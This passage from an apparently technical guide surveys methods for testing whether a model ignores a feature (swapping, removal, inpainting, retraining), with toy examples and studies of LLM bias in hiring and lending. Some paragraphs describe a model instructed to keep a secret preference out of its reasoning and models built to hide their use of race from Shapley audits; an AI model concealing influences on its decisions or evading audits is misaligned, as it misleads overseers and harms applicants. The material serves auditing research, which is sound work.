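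To check the filter, one of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and these ratings were within one point of the filter's on 80% of the pairs. This is fairly loose agreement on a five-point scale, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some confounded pairs probably got through.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the *discordant pairs*, in which the model accepts one version and rejects the other. If the concept has no effect, about half of these pairs should favor each version. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are discordant, and the model accepts only the stronger version in 70 and only the weaker version in 30. The effect is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.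 Arcuschin and colleagues tested many concepts at once, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts.

Random variation between runs does not create a false effect in the split, because it adds to both sides equally. This matters here because they ran the models with random sampling turned on. But as with model B, a concept that changed many decisions, half in each direction, would pass the test.

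They found 52 significant effects, counting each combination of concept, model and task separately. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Less expectedly, QwQ-32B was 4.0 points more likely to interview applicants whose CV mentioned Spanish, for a job that did not require it, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal English.

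In one pair of loan applications from a janitor with an income of $156,564, the only difference was whether the applicant was Caucasian or African American. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a possible sign of fraud for the Caucasian applicant and as a strength for the African American applicant, and approved only the African American applicant. Over 1,490 applications, naming a minority ethnicity raised the model's approval rate by 6.0 points.

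To see how much the pipeline misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one of the Gemma models to apply a secret preference and keep it out of its written reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of 40 preferences and got the direction right each time. But these were strong, deliberate biases, and weaker natural ones are harder to find. With the usual number of pairs, the test could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points.

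The absence of a finding is not evidence that a model ignores a concept. The study looked for influences that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, so it discarded any concept that the model cited in more than 30% of the relevant responses. Grok 4.1 Fast had few reported effects partly because it often discussed applicants' backgrounds openly. The study also dropped concepts whose edits were confounded, such as CV length, so these remain untested.

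### What swapping costs

A swap test on n images takes 2n model runs for a feature with two values, and n more for each further value. Each two-valued feature added to a joint swap doubles the number of runs, so trying every combination of the tag, contrast and border takes eight runs per image, and ten such features would take 1,024. Most testers therefore swap each feature alone and then a few combinations they have reason to suspect.

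The compute a run needs depends on the model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues doubled their compute by presenting questions in both orders, and collected 1,638,000 decisions in total. One mid-sized model that writes out long reasoning before it answers accounted for 83% of their 349 hours of GPU time. Repeating some inputs unchanged to measure noise takes more compute, but a few hundred repeats usually add little compared with the main test.

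Editing a tag costs almost nothing once someone has written a script to find it. Rewriting text with a language model is also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on their whole search, or about $97 per reported effect. This included $3,512 for 2.29 million responses from the models under test, $1,247 for writing the edited versions and $111 for the filter. They saved about a third of the cost of an exhaustive search by stopping early on concepts that were clearly significant or clearly unlikely to become so.

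Checking the edits takes human time, which neither budget includes. Reber and colleagues read their rewriter's output and found that it sometimes answered a question instead of rephrasing it, so they revised its instructions. The rewriter also handled texts with no clear tone badly. Its negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". For this problem, they could only avoid datasets with many such texts.

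## Removing or painting over the feature at test time

A *removal test* takes the feature out of the input, leaves the rest alone, and compares the outputs before and after. It is useful when a feature, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray, has no obvious alternative to substitute in a swap test. It can also test whether mentioning race at all changes a decision, which swapping one race for another can't reveal.

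Removing a feature is difficult because a fixed model always needs some input. Model B can't compute t XOR g without a value for t, an image with the tag cut out still has pixels where the tag was, and deleting a word from a sentence produces another sentence, which may be ungrammatical. Every removal is therefore a replacement, and the result depends on the replacement as well as on the feature.

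Testers use four main kinds of filling, and each answers a different question:

- A *constant*, such as a black patch or the average colour of the dataset. The test shows how the model reacts to that particular patch.
- *Noise*, such as a random colour for every pixel. The test shows how the model reacts when the region contains no recognisable content.
- A *random draw* from the feature's overall distribution, such as the tag area of another image picked at random. The test shows whether the output changes when the feature takes a real value that has nothing to do with the rest of the input. In a table of data, shuffling one column does this for every row at once, a procedure known as permutation.
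- A *conditional draw*, a value that is plausible given the rest of the input. For images this means *inpainting*, in which a generative model fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. The test shows whether the model gets anything from the feature that the rest of the input does not already reveal.

Filling a feature with a constant or noise can produce an input for which the model's behaviour on real images does not determine its output. Suppose a tester fills model B's tag with 0.5, halfway between absent and present. XOR is undefined at 0.5, so the output depends on how the network computes it. The expressions t + g − 2tg and (t − g)² both equal t XOR g when t and g are 0 or 1. At t = 0.5, the first gives 0.5 and the second 0.25, whether g is 0 or 1. Two networks that use these expressions would therefore agree on every real image but score the filled image at s + 0.2 and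 s + 0.1.

### The example models under each filling

The other fillings use only real values of the tag, so the formulas determine the results. The table gives the share of images whose score changes.

| Model | Constant (no tag) | Random draw of the tag | Conditional draw of the tag | Conditional draw of tag, contrast and border together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 32% |
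| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| E | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0 | 0.0032% |

For model B, the constant changes the score of every tagged image by 0.4 and leaves the scores of untagged images unchanged. A test that uses the constant therefore misses the same cases as a swap run in only one direction.

Half the time, a random draw picks the value the image already had. Otherwise, the tag flips and model B's score moves by 0.4. The average absolute change is therefore 0.2, compared with 0.4 in a swap test. The gap widens when one value is rare. If only 1% of images carried a tag, a random draw would change the tag on about 2% of images, while a swap would change it on all of them.

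A conditional draw never changes model B's score. High contrast and a wide border occur only with a tag, so any filling that fits them must restore the tag exactly as it was. Model B therefore passes the test falsely, and even a model whose score was simply t would pass.

The last column shows a partial remedy, removing the tag along with everything that reveals it. The removed features are then filled in using only the diagnosis, the orientation and the rare flag. Since 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones come from the tagged hospital, the redrawn hospital features differ from the originals with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Models B, C and D all react. But this result doesn't show which of the three features a model uses, and the method depends on the tester knowing which features to remove.

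A tester can detect the problem by recording how often the filled-in content differs from the original. In the conditional test of the tag, they never differ, so the model's input never changes.

### The dispute over random and conditional draws

Researchers have debated these two fillings mainly in work on permutation and on Shapley values, which credit features by revealing them one at a time. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue on causal grounds for random draws. They distinguish an object's true features from the inputs fed into the algorithm. The hospital links the tag to the contrast in the world, but the algorithm receives them as separate inputs, each of which can affect the output. So when the tester fixes some inputs, the rest should be drawn from their usual joint distribution, regardless of the fixed values.

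Their example has two binary features that are always equal and a function that returns the first. When both features are 1, conditional draws give each a Shapley value of 1/4, so the unused second feature gets credit, as the tag did for model A. Random draws give the second feature zero. A removal test with conditional draws makes the opposite error on this function. It restores the first feature from the second, so removing the only feature the function uses doesn't change the output. Shapley values avoid this error because the calculation also includes removing both features at once.

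Correlation short of perfect redundancy also hides part of the effect. In a linear model with coefficient β on a normally distributed feature of variance 1, replacing the feature with a random draw gives a mean squared change in output of 2β². Replacing it with a draw conditioned on the other inputs gives 2β²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the feature's correlation with the best linear prediction of it from those inputs. The conditional test therefore captures 19% of the effect at ρ = 0.9 and only 2% at ρ = 0.99.

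Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this shrinkage *correlation distortion*. They warn that it could lead people to dismiss a feature on which the function depends strongly, and they propose as an axiom that importance should be zero if and only if the function does not use the feature. But they also call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain", because the corrected measures rely on regions with little data, where estimates are poor. This is a problem for statisticians estimating an unknown relationship, but someone with a trained model can run it on any input and get its actual output.

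A model's outputs on randomly drawn feature values may be meaningless. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. When all the features were independent, permutation ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation applied to random forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three other features with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The ranking stayed correct for linear models, because the true relationship was linear and they could extrapolate it correctly beyond the data.

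A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁. A random forest learned to ignore x₂ where there were data, but its predictions varied with both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners, which makes x₂ look important.

The forest does depend on x₂ in those corners, so permutation gives a correct result for someone testing the model itself. Hooker and Mentch treat that result as an error, which it is for a scientist who wants to know what drives the outcome. The dependence matters only if such inputs occur, but a hospital could easily produce them by changing its tags.

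Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the strongest case for conditional draws. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether somebody earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. Its Shapley value for sex fell to zero under random draws but stayed similar to the original network's under conditional draws. They argue that a model can replace sex with a combination of other features that predicts it, and so keep its behaviour on real people without using sex as an input.

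This is the step from s + 0.4t to model D, which uses the contrast instead of the tag. Random draws correctly show that model D does not use the tag, but they don't test whether it treats the two hospitals alike. Conditional Shapley values are identical for any two models that agree on the data, so they reflect the link to the hospital but can't show which feature a model reads. A conditional draw of the tag alone does not detect either model's dependence on the hospital, so Frye and colleagues' argument does not justify the simple removal test.

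They also tested an outlier detector on artificial data with 20 features, where the outliers broke the usual pattern in the first five. The detector was right every time. But with random draws, the five largest Shapley values did not match those five features in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Random splices also break the usual pattern, so the test gave the detector outliers that weren't in the original data.

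A model can also be deliberately built to hide its use of a feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which models relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real people but behaved differently on unrealistic inputs, so that random-draw Shapley values showed no use of the feature. This deception is harder to hide when a test compares the model's output on each altered input with its output on the original. If the output for a real person depends on race, and the altered copy triggers innocent-looking behaviour, the two outputs will differ unless the innocent behaviour matches the original output on every such copy, in which case the model no longer uses the feature on the data.

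Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to fill in a removed feature depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from random draws than when it came from draws conditioned on the remaining features, because the random draws picked out the features the model used. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the right genes because it spread credit among correlated ones.

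Chen and colleagues also trained a model of mortality on four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still credited body mass index, which correlates with waist size. They suggest this could help reveal a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its proxies.

The disagreement continues. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reject random draws because of the unrealistic inputs. They write both measures in the same form,

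½ E[ (f(t′, w) − f(t, w))² ],

where t′ comes either from the feature's overall distribution or from its distribution given w. For model B the random version is ½ × ½ × 0.16 = 0.04 and the conditional version is zero. They cite a proof by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the random version is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. When other features are perfectly correlated, "depend" needs care. Model C scores zero, so a zero establishes non-use on the data but not strict non-use.

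One alternative, suited to features with many values, divides the feature's range into narrow intervals and compares the model's outputs at the two ends of the interval that contains each data point. The altered inputs stay close to real ones. The feature still changes a little even when the other features predict it perfectly, so the test can detect whether the model uses it. The method doesn't help with a tag that is either present or absent.

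Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, uses conditional draws but says that the choice between conditional and random draws is "not a settled matter" and that they measure different quantities. For the narrower question of whether a fixed model ignores a feature, random draws or swaps fit the definition of non-use on the data better because they can try every value of the feature. A conditional draw is still useful when it changes the output, because both inputs are plausible and an impossible image can't explain the change.

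### What blank patches do to image classifiers

Most removal tests on images have filled the removed region with a constant color, usually black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects two kinds of network. A *convolutional network* slides small filters over the whole image, so it needs pixels everywhere. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and works with the set of tokens. A tester can therefore drop a region's tokens without replacing them.

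One experiment used 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection in which each photo has one of 1,000 labels. It removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. It blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped their tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size.

With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the black squares looked like those objects. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the network's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. ViT-S kept its original prediction through much more masking, and when its prediction did change, it was usually to a related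 class.

ResNet-50 was still similarly biased when the removed patches were filled with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but it does not remove the feature, because people could still roughly recognise fully blurred photos. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping tokens, ViT-S was still much less affected than ResNet-50, so part of the transformer's advantage comes from its design, although dropping tokens reduced the effect further.

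One experiment comes close to a test of reliance. It covered the people in 21,634 photos with black rectangles and checked whether ResNet-50 and a transformer still detected the same other objects. ResNet-50's detections changed more than the transformer's. A tester who looked only at ResNet-50 might conclude that it relies heavily on people to recognise objects, even though some of the change was a reaction to the rectangles. The two networks may also rely on people to different degrees, which could explain some of the gap between them.

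Blacking out patches can also bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, blacking out regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when those regions excluded the central patches, where tumours are most likely. The blacked-out patches stayed in the input as black squares and were not removed from it.

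They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on blanked and on clean inputs:

bias = Σ q(c) log( q(c) / p(c) ),

where p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of blanked ones. If the model reports a tumour in 50% of clean scans and 10% of blanked ones, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms. The measure is zero if as many predictions flip one way as the other, so it can miss a reaction like model B's.

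Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores, chosen so that predictions on blanked inputs match the original predictions on clean ones. For a two-class model this means fitting six numbers, and in their tests it was competitive with full retraining. Fitting the correction on images with the tag removed could invalidate a removal test. If removing the tag always lowered a score by 0.4, the correction could add 0.4 back, and a model that depends on the tag would pass. Fitting it on images with other patches blanked would reduce that risk.

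For a small tag, the simplest safeguard is to blank a patch of background of the same size and measure how much the score changes. If it changes as much as when the tag is blanked, the test has not isolated the tag's effect. A black patch could also hide the model's reliance on the tag by raising the score as much as losing the tag lowers it, so the model would wrongly pass.

### Inpainting as a test of reliance

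Several recent methods use inpainting, which avoids the black squares. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) adapts LIME, a popular attribution method that switches regions of an image on and off. LIME normally fills a switched-off region with its average colour, but the new version repaints it with an inpainting model and lets the user enlarge the repainted area. Enlarging it can help because a visible strap or shadow may lead the inpainting model to restore the object that the tester wanted to remove.

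*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) applies the idea to backdoors, hidden patterns that make a classifier give an output chosen by an attacker. Its method repaints one region of the image at a time and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes, without access to the classifier's internals. Conditional filling suits this problem because the generator can't infer an attacker's pattern from the rest of an ordinary photo and so is unlikely to restore it, whereas it can infer the hospital's tag from the image's contrast and border.

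An inpainter's training also affects how faithfully it restores a feature. A generator trained on this hospital's own X-rays may well repaint the tag, while one trained on general photos will more likely paint plain background. With the second generator, the test is closer to swapping "tag" for "no tag" than to a true conditional draw, so it is better at detecting whether the model uses the tag.

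The instructions given to the generator also change the test. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and repaints one object at a time. It rejects blur, which can preserve a region's meaning, and flat colour, which adds a new meaning. Before the repainting, another AI model receives the question and the correct answer and lists things that should or shouldn't appear in the region to make that answer false. If the tested model's answer then changes, it has used the region, but this doesn't show how the model would react to ordinary, neutral content there.

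### Removing and inserting pacemakers, drains and rulers

In medical images, a tester usually wants to remove one known object and keep the disease. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, do this with a *diffusion model*, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Their method, FastDiME, works as follows:

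1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the original image.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises the object, for example a pacemaker, steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. From about halfway through, find where the image has changed most and restore everything outside that area.

Reversing the target in step 2 inserts the object instead. Either way, the generator conditions the fill on the rest of the image and on an explicit instruction about the feature, so it can't simply restore what was there.

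Weng and colleagues checked the edits by measuring how much the pixels differed on average from the original, how far apart the sets of real and edited images were on a standard statistical distance, and how much the edit changed the confidence of a classifier that detects the object. Editing pacemakers changed that confidence, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.76 on average, but editing chest drains changed it by only 0.22. Many of the drain edits may therefore have been incomplete, and a diagnostic model could seem to ignore drains because they were still visible after editing.

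To see whether the test detects reliance, they trained diagnostic classifiers on data with different amounts of bias. In the most biased training set, every patient with the disease also had the object. In the others, 75% or 50% (the balanced set) did. They then flipped the object in a balanced set of test images and recorded the average absolute change in the predicted probability of disease.

| Diagnosis | Object | 100% | 75% | 50% |
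|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes grow with the bias for all three objects, which is good evidence that the test responds to reliance. But the last column suggests that the changes are not purely effects of the object. A classifier trained on balanced data had little reason to use pacemakers, yet its predictions still moved by 0.12. Its average signed changes were close to zero in both directions, which suggests that much of the 0.12 came from side effects of the edits. Side effects this large could easily hide a weak dependence on the pacemaker.

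The effect also depended on whether the object was removed or inserted. For the most biased pacemaker classifier, removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.40 on average, and inserting one raised it by 0.26. For chest drains, removal lowered the probability by only 0.04 and insertion raised it by 0.22, so a tester who only removed drains would have seen almost no average effect.

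Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may alter the disease along with the object, since the two occur together in its training data. To limit this, they trained the pacemaker, drain and ruler detectors only on images of diseased patients, so that the detectors could not use the disease to predict the object. The restoring step also protects most of the image. Neither measure guarantees that the area around a pacemaker keeps every sign of heart disease.

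### Telling a language model to ignore a feature

With text, a tester can often leave the feature out entirely and compare a model that never receives the information with one that receives it and is told to ignore it. Christian and Mazor made this comparison for GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (January 2026).

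They adapted a dataset used by Tamkin and co-workers into 65 scenarios requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always the favourable answer. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, making 520 prompts. A further "blinded" version of each scenario mentioned neither gender nor race and used "they". The score was the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no", measured in logits. A shift of 1.34 logits from even odds raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 79%.

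The table shows how far the answers lay, on average, from the answers to the blinded version.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy of the scenario in the same conversation, with an instruction to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

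Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but the instructions mostly reduced the average differences between races and genders. With the redacted copy, those differences were no longer statistically significant. A model could therefore pass a test that compared only group averages even if its individual answers were far from those it would give without the information.

Not all of that drift shows that the model uses race or gender. The unblinded prompts with an instruction differ from the blinded ones in both the personal details and the instruction, and a sentence about discrimination might make a model answer "yes" more often regardless of the applicant. Adding the same sentence to the blinded prompts would separate the two effects. The row without an instruction avoids this problem, although its pronouns still differ from those in the blinded prompts.

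Without any instruction, mentioning race and gender made Qwen's answers more favourable on average, whichever group was mentioned. Removing the information can reveal an effect that is the same for every group, which swaps would miss because the model's answer wouldn't change.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, a method they call *self-blinding*. The models made mistakes when they wrote the redacted prompts themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 sent a redacted prompt in only 24% of cases, and a third of the prompts it sent still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no intervention, and significant differences between groups disappeared.

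The blinded copy can't use words that it never receives, so it doesn't need to be able to ignore them. It could still respond to a proxy elsewhere in the text, such as membership of a women's sports club. The model that called the copy also still has the original details and can overrule the copy's verdict. In a separate experiment on disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

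### What removal costs

Blanking a region takes almost no computation beyond the extra model runs. At the speed that Jain and colleagues report for one older graphics card, running 10,000 photos and their blanked copies through ResNet-50 would take about six seconds. Random draws take just as little computation each, since the values come from other rows or images, but testers usually repeat them to average out chance variation.

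Conditional draws take more work because they require learning which values are plausible. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution of the missing features given the others is usually unknown and has to be approximated. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) adds that errors in that approximation carry over to the results. If the approximation is too loose, it may put a tag on a low-contrast image, which makes the test more like a random draw than the tester intended.

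For images, generating the edits takes most of the computation. FastDiME took 46 minutes to edit 1,000 small photos of faces on one graphics card, compared with just over 12 hours for the method it improves on. At FastDiME's rate, 10,000 photos would take nearly eight hours. A tester must also train the diffusion model and the classifier that steers it, or find existing ones that suit the images. The tester must then look through enough of the edits to check that they remove the object but preserve the signs of disease.

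Self-blinding adds a second model call to each decision, which takes more computation and time. For an offline test, a person or a script can write the blinded versions once and reuse them for every model. Christian and Mazor added only 65 blinded prompts to the 520 that named a race and gender.

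## Removing the feature from the data and retraining

When a tester removes a feature at test time by replacing it with filler, the model may react to the filler as well as to the loss of the feature. For example, ResNet-50 classified half-blackened photos as crossword puzzles. To avoid this, testers can put the same filler into the training images and train a new model, which can then learn to ignore it. Machine-learning researchers use this approach mainly to compare attribution methods, and statisticians use a simpler version to measure how much a single variable matters. The approach has a serious drawback for checking whether an existing model ignores the feature, because it tests the new model instead.

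### How ROAR works

The best-known version is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", a benchmark for attribution methods proposed by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If a method gives its highest scores to the pixels that carry the information, a new model trained without those pixels should do badly. The procedure for one attribution method is:

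1. Train a model on the original images, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average value of their colour channel.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for other percentages, training several models for each, because training is partly random.
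5. Do the same with pixels chosen at random, and compare. A good attribution method should lower the accuracy more than random removal does.

Random removal shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photos. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the photos, but the original network could not use it.

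Removing the pixels that integrated gradients or plain gradients ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. Only two attribution methods clearly beat random removal. Both add noise to many copies of an image and combine the resulting gradients, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

The experiment took a lot of computing. It covered 18 ways of scoring pixels, three collections of photos and five percentages of pixels. Each combination had two versions, one with the top-scoring pixels removed and one with only those pixels kept, which made 540 altered datasets. Training five networks on each took 2,700 runs.

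### A linear example

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label y = 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here z, η and ε are random numbers drawn afresh for each example, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that do not depend on z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading and that ROAR corrects this.

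That is right if the question is which features carry information about the label. But the original linear model really does use the other twelve features. The disturbance η affects all 16 features and is about ten times as large as the signal from z. A least-squares fit uses the twelve to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. Its weights are roughly proportional to

a − d (a·d)/(d·d),

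which is nonzero for every feature. Removing the twelve spoils the subtraction, so accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel η by combining the four informative features among themselves, so it can do without the rest.

A linear model's score can change only if the altered feature has a nonzero weight, so the drop in accuracy without retraining proves that the model used the removed features. A tester who relied on the retrained model's accuracy would have concluded that the original model ignored them.

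### Why the score does not describe the original model

The same problem arises with any kind of model, for three reasons:

1. The retrained model's accuracy depends on the altered data, the learning procedure and chance.
2. The original model can affect that accuracy only by affecting what the tester removes. In ROAR, it does so through the attribution scores.
3. If the tester decides in advance to remove the tag, there are no attribution scores, so the original model has no effect on the result.

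With a cut-off of 0.5, models A to E all diagnose every patient correctly, because the visible sign s always equals the diagnosis. A new model trained without the tag can do the same, so accuracy is 100% before and after retraining, whichever model the tester started with. This is a false pass for model B, whose score depends on the tag for every image, and for model E, whose score depends on it for flagged images.

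The hospital features matter more if the sign is missing from the images. The table gives the best accuracy any model could reach with different sets of features.

| Features available in training | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| All six | 100% |
| All except the tag | 100% |
| All except the sign | 80% |
| All except the sign and the tag | 80% |
| Only orientation and the rare flag | 50% |

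Removing the tag doesn't lower accuracy in the second row, because the sign makes the tag useless, or in the fourth row, because the contrast and the border can replace it. A model that diagnosed the fourth row's patients from the tag alone would be right 80% of the time, and so would a replacement retrained without the tag. Unchanged accuracy can therefore mean that the feature was useless or that something else could replace it, and in both cases the tester still doesn't know whether the original model used it.

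Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, found the same pattern in tabular data. A logistic regression predicted diabetes from health indicators with an F1 score of 0.7318 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The person's general health had the highest SHAP score, but retraining without it lowered the F1 score only to 0.7221. In a simulated dataset, removing the top two features one after the other left the score at 0.7899. When few features remained in the diabetes experiment, removing the top one raised the score from 0.5164 to 0.6716.

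In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so they recommend finding the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all the accurate models of a given type. Models A and B are both perfectly accurate, but only B uses the tag. Retraining without the tag produces another accurate model, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the tester started with A or B.

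A fall in accuracy is more informative. If the original model ignores the tag on real images, then some function of the other features gives the same outputs, so its accuracy can't exceed the best that is possible without the tag:

accuracy of f ≤ highest accuracy of any model that sees only w.

An original model that does better than this limit must be using the tag. But the tester doesn't know the limit, only the accuracy of one retrained model, which may have come from a poor training run. If the original model is more accurate than the retrained one by much more than the variation between runs, it probably used the tag, but this isn't certain.

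The tester also has to compare the retrained model's accuracy with the original model's. If the tester instead trains two new models, one with the tag and one without, and the one without does worse, this shows that a model can learn to use the tag. The original model may still ignore the tag if its developers prevented this, for example by penalising any dependence on it.

### What the benchmark can do

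Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attribution scores. They argue that if accuracy falls, particularly compared with random removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative or redundant. They expect redundancy to become visible as more pixels are removed, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

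This is a reasonable defence of a benchmark that ranks attribution methods. Every method scores the same model on the same images, and a method that finds the informative pixels more often should usually rank higher, even if redundancy hides some of its successes.

The defence is much weaker when the aim is to certify that one model ignores one specific feature. Removing more and more pixels will eventually expose a redundant tag, but by then the contrast and the border will be gone too, so the fall in accuracy can't be traced to any one of them.

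Hooker and colleagues also warn that when a model explicitly selects its features, as a regression does when it sets some weights to zero, a retrained version may start using inputs that the original ignored. They advise blanking out those inputs before retraining. A tester who wants to find out whether a model ignores the tag can't follow this advice, because it requires already knowing the answer.

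### Information in the shape of the removed area

Retraining also creates a problem that a fixed model rarely has. The new model can learn from the position and shape of the filling.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a model must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method finds the object, and the tester covers it with grey. The grey patch shows where the object was, so a retrained model can still answer correctly every time. The attribution method then gets the worst possible score, even though it found exactly the right pixels.

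They analyse this with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the correct class, M the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained model can get from the altered image. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. I(C; M) is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The last term is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known.

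In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels add nothing and the mask reveals the class completely, which is 1 bit of information. The grey patch makes the mask visible in the altered image, so the last term is zero. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling were undetectable, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would be zero, as it should be.

The leak is large on real photos. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks that various attribution methods produced for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos. A separate small network identified almost without error which pixels had been filled with the constant.

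The same leak can spoil a retraining test of the hospital's tag. Suppose a tester puts a grey patch over the tag in the tagged images only. The patch now appears in exactly the images that had a tag, so the retrained model can use the patch in place of the tag. To avoid this, the tester must cover the same area in every image, tagged or not. Tabular data doesn't have this problem if the tester removes the same columns from every row. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this by averaging each feature's scores over the training set, replacing the highest-ranked features with their training means in every row, and retraining.

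### ROAD

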